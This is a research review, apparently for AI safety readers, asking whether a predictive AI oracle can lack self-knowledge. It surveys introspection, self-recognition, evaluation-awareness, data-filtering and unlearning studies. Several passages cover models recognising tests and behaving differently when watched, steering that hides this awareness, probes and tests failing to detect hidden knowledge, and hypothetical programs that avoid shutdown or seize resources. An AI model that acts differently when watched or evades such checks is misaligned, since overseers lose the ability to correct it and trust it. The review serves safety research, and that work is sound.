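
The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts. Shops that publish gloomy accounts may close more often, but observing this doesn't show that the accounts drive customers away. One commenter replied that a system can use background assumptions, such as the assumption that causes come before effects. Bengio answered in the 80,000 Hours interview that the system can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. People can likewise learn about cause and effect from reading a clinical trial they didn't run. The objection therefore doesn't show that the design is impossible, although an AI that can run its own experiments may learn faster.

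LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument on 2 July, limits the argument to the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. LawZero is already working on such agents. It also wants to use the predictor to monitor other companies' AI systems and block their harmful actions.

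In the interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. In the first, his team would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable settings, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, they would take a larger existing model and continue training it with the Scientist AI objective. This would be cheaper and produce a more capable system, but it would lose the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. Bengio hoped that deception would fall as the extra training continued, with no loss of ability. His team had already found loss of ability hard to measure, because most of the open models they tried scored worse on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind. He suspected that the developers had trained these models too closely to the tests.

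He said that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. He thought this was enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

A drop in deception would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show how large C_bad is. To test the assumption that dangerous networks are rare, Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would support it much less strongly, because the search might have missed some. They also suggest checking whether gradients and other training signals can predict which networks are dangerous. If so, training may be favouring dangerous networks even though nobody is rewarding harm.

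## Whether trained models come to know about themselves

Maxwell and Hubinger were arguing about a hypothetical predictor. Researchers can now test real ones, because several developers have published large networks trained to predict text, some with copies saved at each stage of training.

The networks most like Byrnes's oracle are base models, which have learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers train a base model further to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts text, but the text is now sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. In preference training, developers adjust the model to favour the better of two answers. Some developers then add reinforcement learning.

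Most experiments on self-knowledge use assistants, and developers tell assistants what they are. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in training text for the open model OLMo 2. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a collection close to the one the model first learned from, and about 2,664 times per billion in the sample conversations used for fine-tuning. An assistant that calls itself an AI may only be repeating what it was trained to say, so self-knowledge in a base model would be much stronger evidence against Byrnes.

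### Knowing about AI and knowing that one is an AI

An oracle can know a lot about AI and still be self-unaware, as long as it doesn't recognise itself in what it knows. Base models have some of this general knowledge. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) traces research on models' situational awareness to Berglund and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models could reason about their situation without examples in the prompt. In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about its own nature and circumstances. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) reports that base models scored above chance on it and assistants noticeably higher. But a base model that has read about language models can continue a quiz about them correctly without applying the answers to itself.

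Šekrst looked for that further step by giving the same 40 prompts to copies of two small models saved during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Pythia-410M was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common. Of its 42,500 continuations, 62 contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidental. OLMo 2 1B was trained on text that included some chatbot transcripts. It mentioned AIs in the third person in 29 per cent of its continuations but wrote as one in only about 2 per cent, and 74 per cent of those first-person statements were responses to a request for a story about a chatbot. The rate of first-person statements levelled off early and didn't rise over trillions of further tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, on less than a six-thousandth as much text, made them common.

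Even the finished assistant did not describe itself consistently. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it answered no 23 times out of 25, but when she told it to ignore its guidelines, it answered yes 19 times out of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day 24 times out of 25, with walks by the river and birdsong. It made first-person statements about being an AI in 33.8 per cent of continuations with the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, and in 5.2 per cent without it.

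Maczan found a similar gap between base models and assistants in eight pairs with up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable settings of a network. Another AI model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the writer referred to itself. On prompts that invited self-reference, base models averaged 0.72 and assistants 1.90. Some of those prompts implied that the writer was a computer, for instance by asking what was happening "computationally" during the response. On prompts that left the subject open, base models averaged 0.04 and assistants 0.63.

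These results are weaker evidence of ignorance than they look, because a base model's output can reveal self-knowledge but can't rule it out. A base model writes whatever the document probably contains, and people wrote nearly all the documents it learned from. Even if it represented itself internally, it would predict a diary more accurately by continuing it as a person would, for example with a description of birdsong.

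### Knowing one's own habits

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model can describe a habit it acquired in fine-tuning without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments on open assistants. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to safe ones, then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All its answers counted as self-aware, as did 85 per cent of the answers from a model that had learned to write insecure code. A third model had learned to trick another player into saying a secret word, and 66 or 56 per cent of its answers counted as self-aware, depending on the word.

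Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models answered before this training, but another of their experiments gives a rough comparison. They reproduced most of the effect with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations as it runs. When they used a vector from the wrong task, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers counted as self-aware.

Since a single vector is enough, the result may have an explanation that doesn't involve self-knowledge. A vector that pushes a model towards risky choices may also make it more likely to say "risk", whoever the question is about. Asking the same model how other people gamble would help to distinguish this explanation from self-knowledge.

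In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) included a control of this kind. They gave nine behavioural tests to small and frontier assistants from six laboratories. In one test they measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

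| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the same questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

If the models had special knowledge of their own habits, they should have done best when asked about themselves. Frontier models weren't detectably better at this than small ones. On some of the tests, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so a lack of differences to learn doesn't explain the poor results.

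The result probably differs from Betley's because fine-tuning gives a model one strong habit and the questions are then about that habit, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about many weaker tendencies that vary from one situation to the next. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

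The word "you" did have one reliable effect. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. By Byrnes's definition, a system with a belief about "me" would be self-aware even if the belief were false. But the bias may only be a habit of speaking well of the assistant, which these tests can't distinguish from a belief.

### Noticing one's own thoughts

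In the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes gave "I am thinking about turtles" as an example of the self-knowledge he wanted to keep out of the world-model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested assistants for very similar self-knowledge. He recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, in which he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts this way and asked whether it detected one.

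At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, an assistant made by Anthropic, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still far below 20 per cent. The injections also didn't make the model answer yes to unrelated questions.

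None of the base models Lindsey tried reported injected thoughts more often when they were present than when they were absent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reported an injected thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without one and in about 40 to 42 per cent of trials with one, except at the highest injection strength. A base model predicts how a dialogue about injected thoughts would continue, and "yes" is a plausible continuation whether or not a thought was injected.

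The same paper tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training. The ability appeared only with preference training. The researchers then repeated that stage with different data, leaving out one subject area at a time. The ability appeared every time, so it didn't depend on any particular lesson about introspection. They also found that Gemma's trained tendency to refuse was hiding part of the ability. When they removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

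Other teams have reproduced the basic effect in open models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, and the model still showed signs of detecting the concept later. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, but that some evidence of introspection remains after further controls.

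The disagreement is now about what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection is accurate and asks whether models represent their own states or only react to something irregular and report it. The second possibility would resemble a person stumbling over a misprint while reading aloud, which doesn't require thinking about how reading works. The paper also describes a critique by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models notice an anomaly but can't reliably identify the concept and often guess common words. *Latent Introspection* mentions another result, in which models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to the text they were reading.

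If a model registers that the oddity is in its own processing, it isn't self-unaware by Byrnes's definition, though it might be if it registers only that something is odd. Either way, information about its processing has reached its answers, which his type-checking design was supposed to prevent.

### Recognising one's own words

Machine M's learner could have identified itself by comparing its guesses with M's printouts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether language models can use a similar clue. They measured how certain a model was about the next token while it read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by that model and some by others. Each of five large assistants was most certain when reading its own text. The effect was nearly absent in assistants with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

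The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, but it was reading text written by the assistant version rather than its own. OLMo 3 32B was a fairer test because each saved copy read text that it had written, and the base copy again showed essentially no difference. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a similar, earlier result by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found that the assistant version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text, while the base version did poorly.

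A familiar style is easier to predict, so greater certainty doesn't require the thought "I wrote this". Lindsey's other experiments come closer to finding that thought. He asked Claude to say the first word that came to mind, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect. Claude's answer therefore depended on a record of what it had been about to say.

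Base models have some of the information needed for such a comparison. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the activations of Llama's base version track how surprising each new token is, given the model's own previous prediction. A Transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them when it processes later ones, so its design does not separate information about the world from information about its own computation. But the base model might represent the surprise as a fact about the text, in which case it would have no concept of itself.

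### Recognising a test

A model that knows it is being tested could behave well only for the test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found a strong correlation between models' and people's judgements of whether a scenario was authentic. Clues that a scenario was a test included technical terms, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

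Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They calculated a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the direction separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer of every model, it correctly ranked a randomly chosen conversation and test question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It also separated the two in base versions of Olmo 3, the only base models they tested.

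This is the clearest positive result for base models on any of these abilities, but it doesn't show that they know about themselves. Predicting text well requires telling an exam question from a casual chat, and a model could do that without knowing that it is being tested itself. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Pushing the activations along the direction made such remarks more common in several models, so the signal can influence what they write.

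### Maxwell's expectation and Hubinger's

Four of these studies used models from the OLMo family, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Together they show when each ability appears:

| What the researchers measured | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations written as an AI (Šekrst) | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| Detection rate for injected thoughts, minus false alarms (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | No ability to tell | −11.5 points | +9.8 points |
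| Greater certainty when reading its own text (Asvin G. and Lindsey) | Essentially none | Only in the assistant's turns | In every format |
| Internal difference between tests and chats (Heidari and colleagues) | Present | Stronger | Little change |

The base models look much as Maxwell expected. They know about AI systems and can write a story about a chatbot, but these tests found no sign that they single out any system as themselves. Maxwell also thought that an ego would require special code, and the later training stages are evidence against that. OLMo came to recognise its own text and notice injected thoughts after developers trained it to produce the lines of one character, the assistant, and nobody wrote code for either ability. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this focus on a single speaker may explain the change.

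Hubinger's argument hasn't had a fair test in base models, because it applies only when a network must model itself in detail to fit its training data. Pretraining data contain a lot about AI in general but very little about the particular network being trained, so there is hardly any duplication to remove.

Evidence from further training is mixed. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, as they would if they could reuse their own machinery. Song and colleagues, whose reply Lindsey describes, argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. That would still be reuse, but without any idea of "me", which was Maxwell's point about the staplers. However, Lindsey also cites an earlier case study in which the mechanism that registers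 whether a model knows about a person appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. That model seems to have kept a rough, separate description of its own knowledge, although sharing the retrieval mechanisms would have made one unnecessary.

Self-recognition can appear without the mechanism Finnveden described, in which training selects for self-knowledge when a model's predictions affect its own score. Supervised fine-tuning and the form of preference training used for OLMo both use fixed text, yet the ability still appeared. The postdictive data that Byrnes recommended as a safeguard would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

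Byrnes's oracle could avoid these later stages, since he planned to question it by having it fill in gaps in text. But the largest base model of stated size in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and self-recognition in assistants grew with size, so a much larger base model might behave differently. Further training can also easily end a base model's ignorance of itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that after preference training was applied directly to the OLMo base model, its detection rate for injected thoughts rose to 8.4 points above its false-alarm rate. A developer who used such training only to make the oracle's answers more helpful might give it the same ability by accident.

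## Whether self-knowledge can be kept out, removed and shown to be absent

The base models in these experiments showed little sign of self-knowledge, but nobody had deliberately made them that way. A developer who wanted a much larger oracle to lack self-knowledge could try to keep it out during training or remove it afterwards, and would then have to show that none was left. Most of the relevant research is about knowledge of dangerous biology, because developers want to release models that can't help anyone make a weapon.

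### Ignorance of a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons from the training data. A keyword filter flagged documents containing two or more terms such as "pathogen". A small classifier could then decide which flagged documents to discard. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

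The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They scored no better than chance on questions about the missing biology when they couldn't compare possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material.

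So a developer can make a real network durably ignorant of a subject. It is less clear that "myself" is such a subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on biology because the facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents. They think it works less well on general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on precise facts. Facts about AI are like the biology facts, since a filter can find the documents that contain them. But no document contains the fact that the network reading it is the system it describes. A network could learn that only from its own processing or from what people tell it, so it might learn it even if the facts about AI were filtered out.

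The experiments on injected thoughts suggest that this difference matters. Unrelated text couldn't restore the missing biology, but preference training taught OLMo to notice injected thoughts no matter which subject the researchers left out. If noticing them counts as self-knowledge, filtering by subject would not have kept it out.

Filtering also can't control what a model reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in front of each question, the filtered models answered well. An oracle could likewise learn about itself from a news story or from a prompt that begins "You are an AI". Material for retraining a model is also easier to find on this subject than on dangerous biology. Explanations of what a language model is are free, while the researchers note that the data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

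### Filtering out AI

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023; ML is machine learning) proposed filtering training data specifically to limit a model's self-knowledge. To deceive its trainers, a model would need to know that it was in training, how gradient descent works, what its overseers were looking for, and that people would later use it under looser supervision. The post recommends removing documents about how such models work, "to help prevent self-awareness", and documents about methods for detecting misbehaviour. Its rough guess is that leaving out two forums and the machine-learning preprints would remove about 80 per cent of the relevant material, but it says a superintelligent AI might infer the rest.

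The closest experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining*, where Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories about badly behaved AI systems make models behave badly. They used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about villains such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other text. They then gave the filtered model and an unfiltered one thousands of dilemmas in which one of two actions was misaligned, for example avoiding a shutdown. On one set of questions, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. On another set, the figures were 22 and 40 per cent. After identical further training, the two models' average scores on seven tests of ability were 0.48 and 0.49.

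Filtering can therefore remove most text about AI from the training data with little harm to the model, at least at this size. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering reduced the model's knowledge of itself, because the filter was designed to keep basic facts about AI and each dilemma came with a statement that the model was an AI.

In the same study, Tice and colleagues trained another model on unfiltered data plus millions of invented documents about AI systems that behaved well. This model chose the misaligned action only 9 per cent of the time on the first set. The researchers think the filtered model did worse because its training data contained hardly any examples of an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it. A developer who cares about behaviour would therefore probably leave the data unfiltered and add more about AI, which is the opposite of what Byrnes's oracle needs.

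Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98 per cent of the documents it should, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags should have been flagged. With those error rates, a filter applied to a corpus containing a million documents about AI would miss 20,000 of them and discard about 1.25 million other documents.

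Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering became more effective with scale, even though larger models might be expected to learn more from the documents that slip through. They filtered out individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. The method could also tolerate labelling mistakes, given enough computing power in pretraining.

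### Models that stop before computers

Developers who train a model only on text from before a cut-off date don't have to recognise every document about AI. Several teams have trained models only on old text, mainly to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models of this kind, lists Ranke-4B, a family with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English text published from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text up to the end of 1930.

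Their experience shows that even a simple rule is hard to enforce. Scanned books carry library stamps, donors' names and modern introductions, and some files have the wrong date. Modern transcription software reads old print more accurately than older programs but sometimes inserts modern facts. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, and an earlier version could name the president of the United States in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. Luo and colleagues removed several kinds of modern residue but still describe removing all of it as challenging.

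Luo and colleagues also tested what their model didn't know by measuring how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well, while a modern model's performance stayed fairly constant across the centuries. This is good evidence about the average event, but a model could predict descriptions of the 1950s poorly in general and still have been trained on text about one particular machine.

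Teaching such a model to answer questions is another way for modern influence to leak in. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a current version of Claude judge its answers. They accept that this had an anachronistic influence on its behaviour, and after this training the earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They took answers from old documents and rejected any answer containing a word or number that wasn't in its source, except for common words such as "the".

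None of this shows that the models lack a self-model. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that they were "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their cut-off dates by introspection. If that is why they don't know the dates, they may be able to work them out as they improve. Talkie's makers already found that models trained on pre-1931 text could write very simple programs in Python, a modern programming language, after seeing a few examples.

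These models would still be useful for experiments. If researchers injected a concept into one of them and it reported the injection, they would have evidence that a network can detect its own states even when trained on almost no text about AI. If only models trained on such text could do it, filtering would look much more promising.

### Working out what is missing

Filtering out every document that states a fact can still leave clues from which a model can infer it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether models could make such inferences. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". Each place was at least 2,000 kilometres from every known city it was paired with. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris, and name its country and a food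 people ate there, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. Other models could learn how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or define a mathematical function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

The models were unreliable on harder problems, and they had thousands of clean examples to learn from. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave both, so the ability seemed to grow with model size. This complicates Rathi and Radford's result, because a larger model may lose more from a filter but also make better use of the data that remains. The medical experiments don't show which effect would be larger for self-knowledge.

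Later work brings the inference closer to a model's own identity. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which a model was trained on text saying that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. The model answered in German when the researchers prompted it as Pangolin, but they still had to tell it that it was Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns the reverse inference, in which models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. A model trained on descriptions of an AI with certain habits, and later on examples of the same habits, might connect the two without being told.

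Hudson and Treutlein worried that an oracle could infer its own existence from the statement that "machines can make predictions". The distance experiment suggests that this statement alone wouldn't be enough. The model could identify City 50337 because every distance depended on where the city was. But people wrote nearly all of a base model's training data, and what they wrote doesn't depend on which machine will read it. The oracle could use the statement to form a hypothesis about what it might be, but it would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of its own guesses.

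The commenter's former employer could still narrow each anonymised customer down to about three people, which is a similar problem. If the company had a million customers, identifying one would take about 20 bits of information, and the anonymised data still held about 18 of those bits. But those data described the customers, whereas historical text doesn't describe the oracle. The comparison becomes much closer once the oracle reads logs, users' replies or news about its own answers.

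Text written by other AI systems is a less obvious source of self-knowledge. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. If an assistant's habit of treating itself as an AI could spread in the same way, filtering out words about AI wouldn't stop it. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of adjusting a model by training a small addition to it. If that is right, ordinary pretraining may not be vulnerable. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service adjusts its models.

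### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that this is difficult because a language model stores each fact across many parameters. It distinguishes real forgetting from suppression, in which the knowledge remains but no longer appears in the model's answers.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six unlearning methods on three models. Either the knowledge could be recovered, sometimes just by emphasising keywords in the question, or the method damaged abilities it was not meant to affect. Shilov and colleagues cite other studies in which knowledge returned after training on unrelated tasks or when somebody rephrased a question. Anthropic gave the difficulty of unlearning as a reason for filtering weapons information out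 of pretraining data instead.

Shilov and colleagues tried a method between filtering and unlearning. Before training began, they reserved a small part of a network for biology. When the network trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part changed. For articles with other labels, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero. In a smaller experiment, unlabelled examples of the unwanted material also mostly changed the reserved part, so the method handled labelling mistakes better than filtering did.

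They then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the level of one that had learned biology normally:

| How the researchers limited knowledge of biology | Text that restored it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to reserved parameters, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

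The network had only 254 million parameters, and the method slowed its learning of other subjects by about 6 per cent. Still, the result shows that developers can delete a subject cleanly if they plan for it before training.

A self-model would be much harder to confine, because the method depends on labels. Developers could label articles about AI and conversations in which an assistant calls itself an AI. But a network could learn something about its own processing from any article it reads, even one about cooking or the Roman Empire, because it has to process them all.

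Self-knowledge would be even harder to remove if Hubinger's argument about simplicity is right. If a network predicts its own behaviour with the same machinery it uses for everything else, deleting that machinery would destroy the oracle. Developers could safely remove only the link that marks the machinery as "me", and they would have to find it first. If Maxwell is right that the network instead keeps a rough, separate description of itself, that description would be easier to remove. Hudson and Treutlein expected that removing a specific fact from a model robustly would be hard and might hurt its performance.

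The closest researchers have come to editing self-knowledge directly is changing whether a model thinks it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues steered models both towards and away from this belief. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers changed its behaviour on three separate tasks, while random directions of the same size had no effect. It also describes an experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model. QwQ showed awareness of being tested in 17.8 per cent of cases without steering, 58 per cent when steered one way and 0.8 per cent when steered the other.

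Steering gives impressive control over one belief, that the model is being tested, but it doesn't remove that belief, which can return as soon as the steering stops. A model that has stopped thinking about tests may also still know that it is an AI.

### Looking for something that should not be there

Even if removal succeeded, the developer would still have to verify it, and asking the oracle what it is would not be enough. Šekrst argues that a machine's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the statement refers to that machine and depends on the state it describes. A model that has learned to deny being conscious will deny it whatever is happening inside, so its denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The same applies to an oracle that says it doesn't know what it is.

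Behavioural tests don't rely on the model's account of itself, but they can only give a lower bound on how much knowledge remains. O'Brien and colleagues say this about their own attacks, since a cleverer attack might have recovered more. Suppose a self-model affects one answer in 10,000. A test of 1,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Asking more questions would help only if they included the kind of situation in which the self-model affects the answer.

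*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gives an example of knowledge outlasting its visible effects. Changing the format of the prompts disrupted the models' test-aware behaviour. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, still told tests from ordinary use almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The behaviour alone would have suggested that the awareness was gone. Similarly, in the introspection experiments, Gemma's tendency to refuse had hidden most of its ability to detect injected thoughts.

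Retraining is a stronger test. Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues argue that if many different attempts to restore an ability fail, the model probably lacks the mechanisms for it. Retraining tends to bring back hidden knowledge quickly, because the model doesn't have to learn it from the beginning, as it would if the knowledge were missing. A developer could therefore train a copy of the oracle to recognise itself and measure how long that takes.

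The result would be hard to interpret. The OLMo base model began to detect injected thoughts after preference training, but the training could have uncovered an existing ability or easily created a new one. With biology, researchers can compare a filtered model with one that has certainly read the material and another that certainly hasn't. For self-knowledge, they would need a network that certainly lacks a self-model, which they couldn't get without solving the original problem.

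The remaining option is to examine the oracle's internals with a probe. A probe has to learn from examples, so a developer would have to decide in advance what a self-model looks like. The developer could train a network that deliberately contains one, check that the probe finds it, and then use the probe on the oracle. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate oracles have a self-model, and that the probe detects 80 per cent of those and gives no false positives. An oracle that passes would still have a one-in-six chance of having a self-model. A second probe would reduce that chance only if it could find self-models that the first one misses. Self-models that arise naturally may also not resemble the one the developer planted.

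O'Brien and colleagues list as an open question what ignorance looks like inside a network, and note that little research has addressed it. Finding a self-model would be easier than ruling one out. Even a tool that could interpret only part of an oracle's network might detect a self-model. To show that the oracle has none, developers would need a nearly complete account of how the network works, because any part they couldn't explain might contain one.

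## Whether a predictor can steer the world without knowing that it exists

Even if developers could prove that an oracle had no self-model, they would still need to show that this made it safe. In the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, one participant doubted that such an oracle would be safe, because evolution and financial markets have no self-model, yet both seem to preserve themselves and gather resources.

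### Planning and stumbling

Byrnes replied that a system might act to preserve itself in three ways. It might do so only by chance. It might start by chance and then repeat whatever worked, as bacteria do when natural selection keeps a useful mutation. Or it might foresee the result from the start, as people do. He thought only foresight was unusually dangerous. A self-unaware oracle can't plan this way, because nothing in its world-model is marked as its own action.

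Byrnes admitted that blind repetition can happen in any system, but he thought it was much easier to contain. In a typical disaster story, a program takes control of its building and the power grid so that nobody can switch it off. Random computation would almost never produce such a long sequence of useful steps.

The sequence is easier to find if the early steps bring a reward. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a blind system finds each one once in 1,000 tries (the figures are invented). If only the complete plan brings a reward, the system needs about 10³⁰ tries. If every step brings a reward and the system keeps whatever worked, as evolution did in making eyes and brains, it needs about 10,000.

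The participant who mentioned evolution then described a program whose only goal is to have zeros in its memory. After filling its own memory, it happens to find a security flaw that lets it write zeros elsewhere. Later it finds that certain network messages bring back replies full of zeros, and by sending them it attacks other computers without knowing it. The story ends with radiation that kills all life on Earth. The participant admitted that this would take a lot of luck, but every step produces more zeros, so the program never has to plan ahead. The same participant recalled a real program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer had none left, although it had no information about them.

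Both programs keep learning while they are connected to the things they affect. If an oracle learns only from fixed files and stops learning before anyone uses it, its training can't reinforce a trick for having worked on people. Byrnes soon added those conditions, and his answer to the zeros program needs them, because lacking self-knowledge wouldn't have been enough to stop that program.

### Selection from outside

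Another participant described a form of selection that would affect even an oracle that had stopped learning. If many groups run prediction projects, some oracles will happen to give answers that help their projects survive, and people will close the other projects or copy the survivors. Byrnes answered that companies also copy the cameras their engineers like, and nobody worries about that. But people don't rearrange their lives around a camera's pictures, as they might around an oracle's answers.

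*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that selection can produce this kind of steering in learners far too simple to have a self-model. The first learner was a pair of guesses with no inputs. Both targets varied randomly around zero, so the best guess for each was 0. But if the second guess rose above 0.5, the first target stopped varying at the next step. Making the second guess just above 0.5 instead of 0 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step, but made the first target easier to predict at the next one.

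Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not give up accuracy in the present to make later targets easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving learners often did this.

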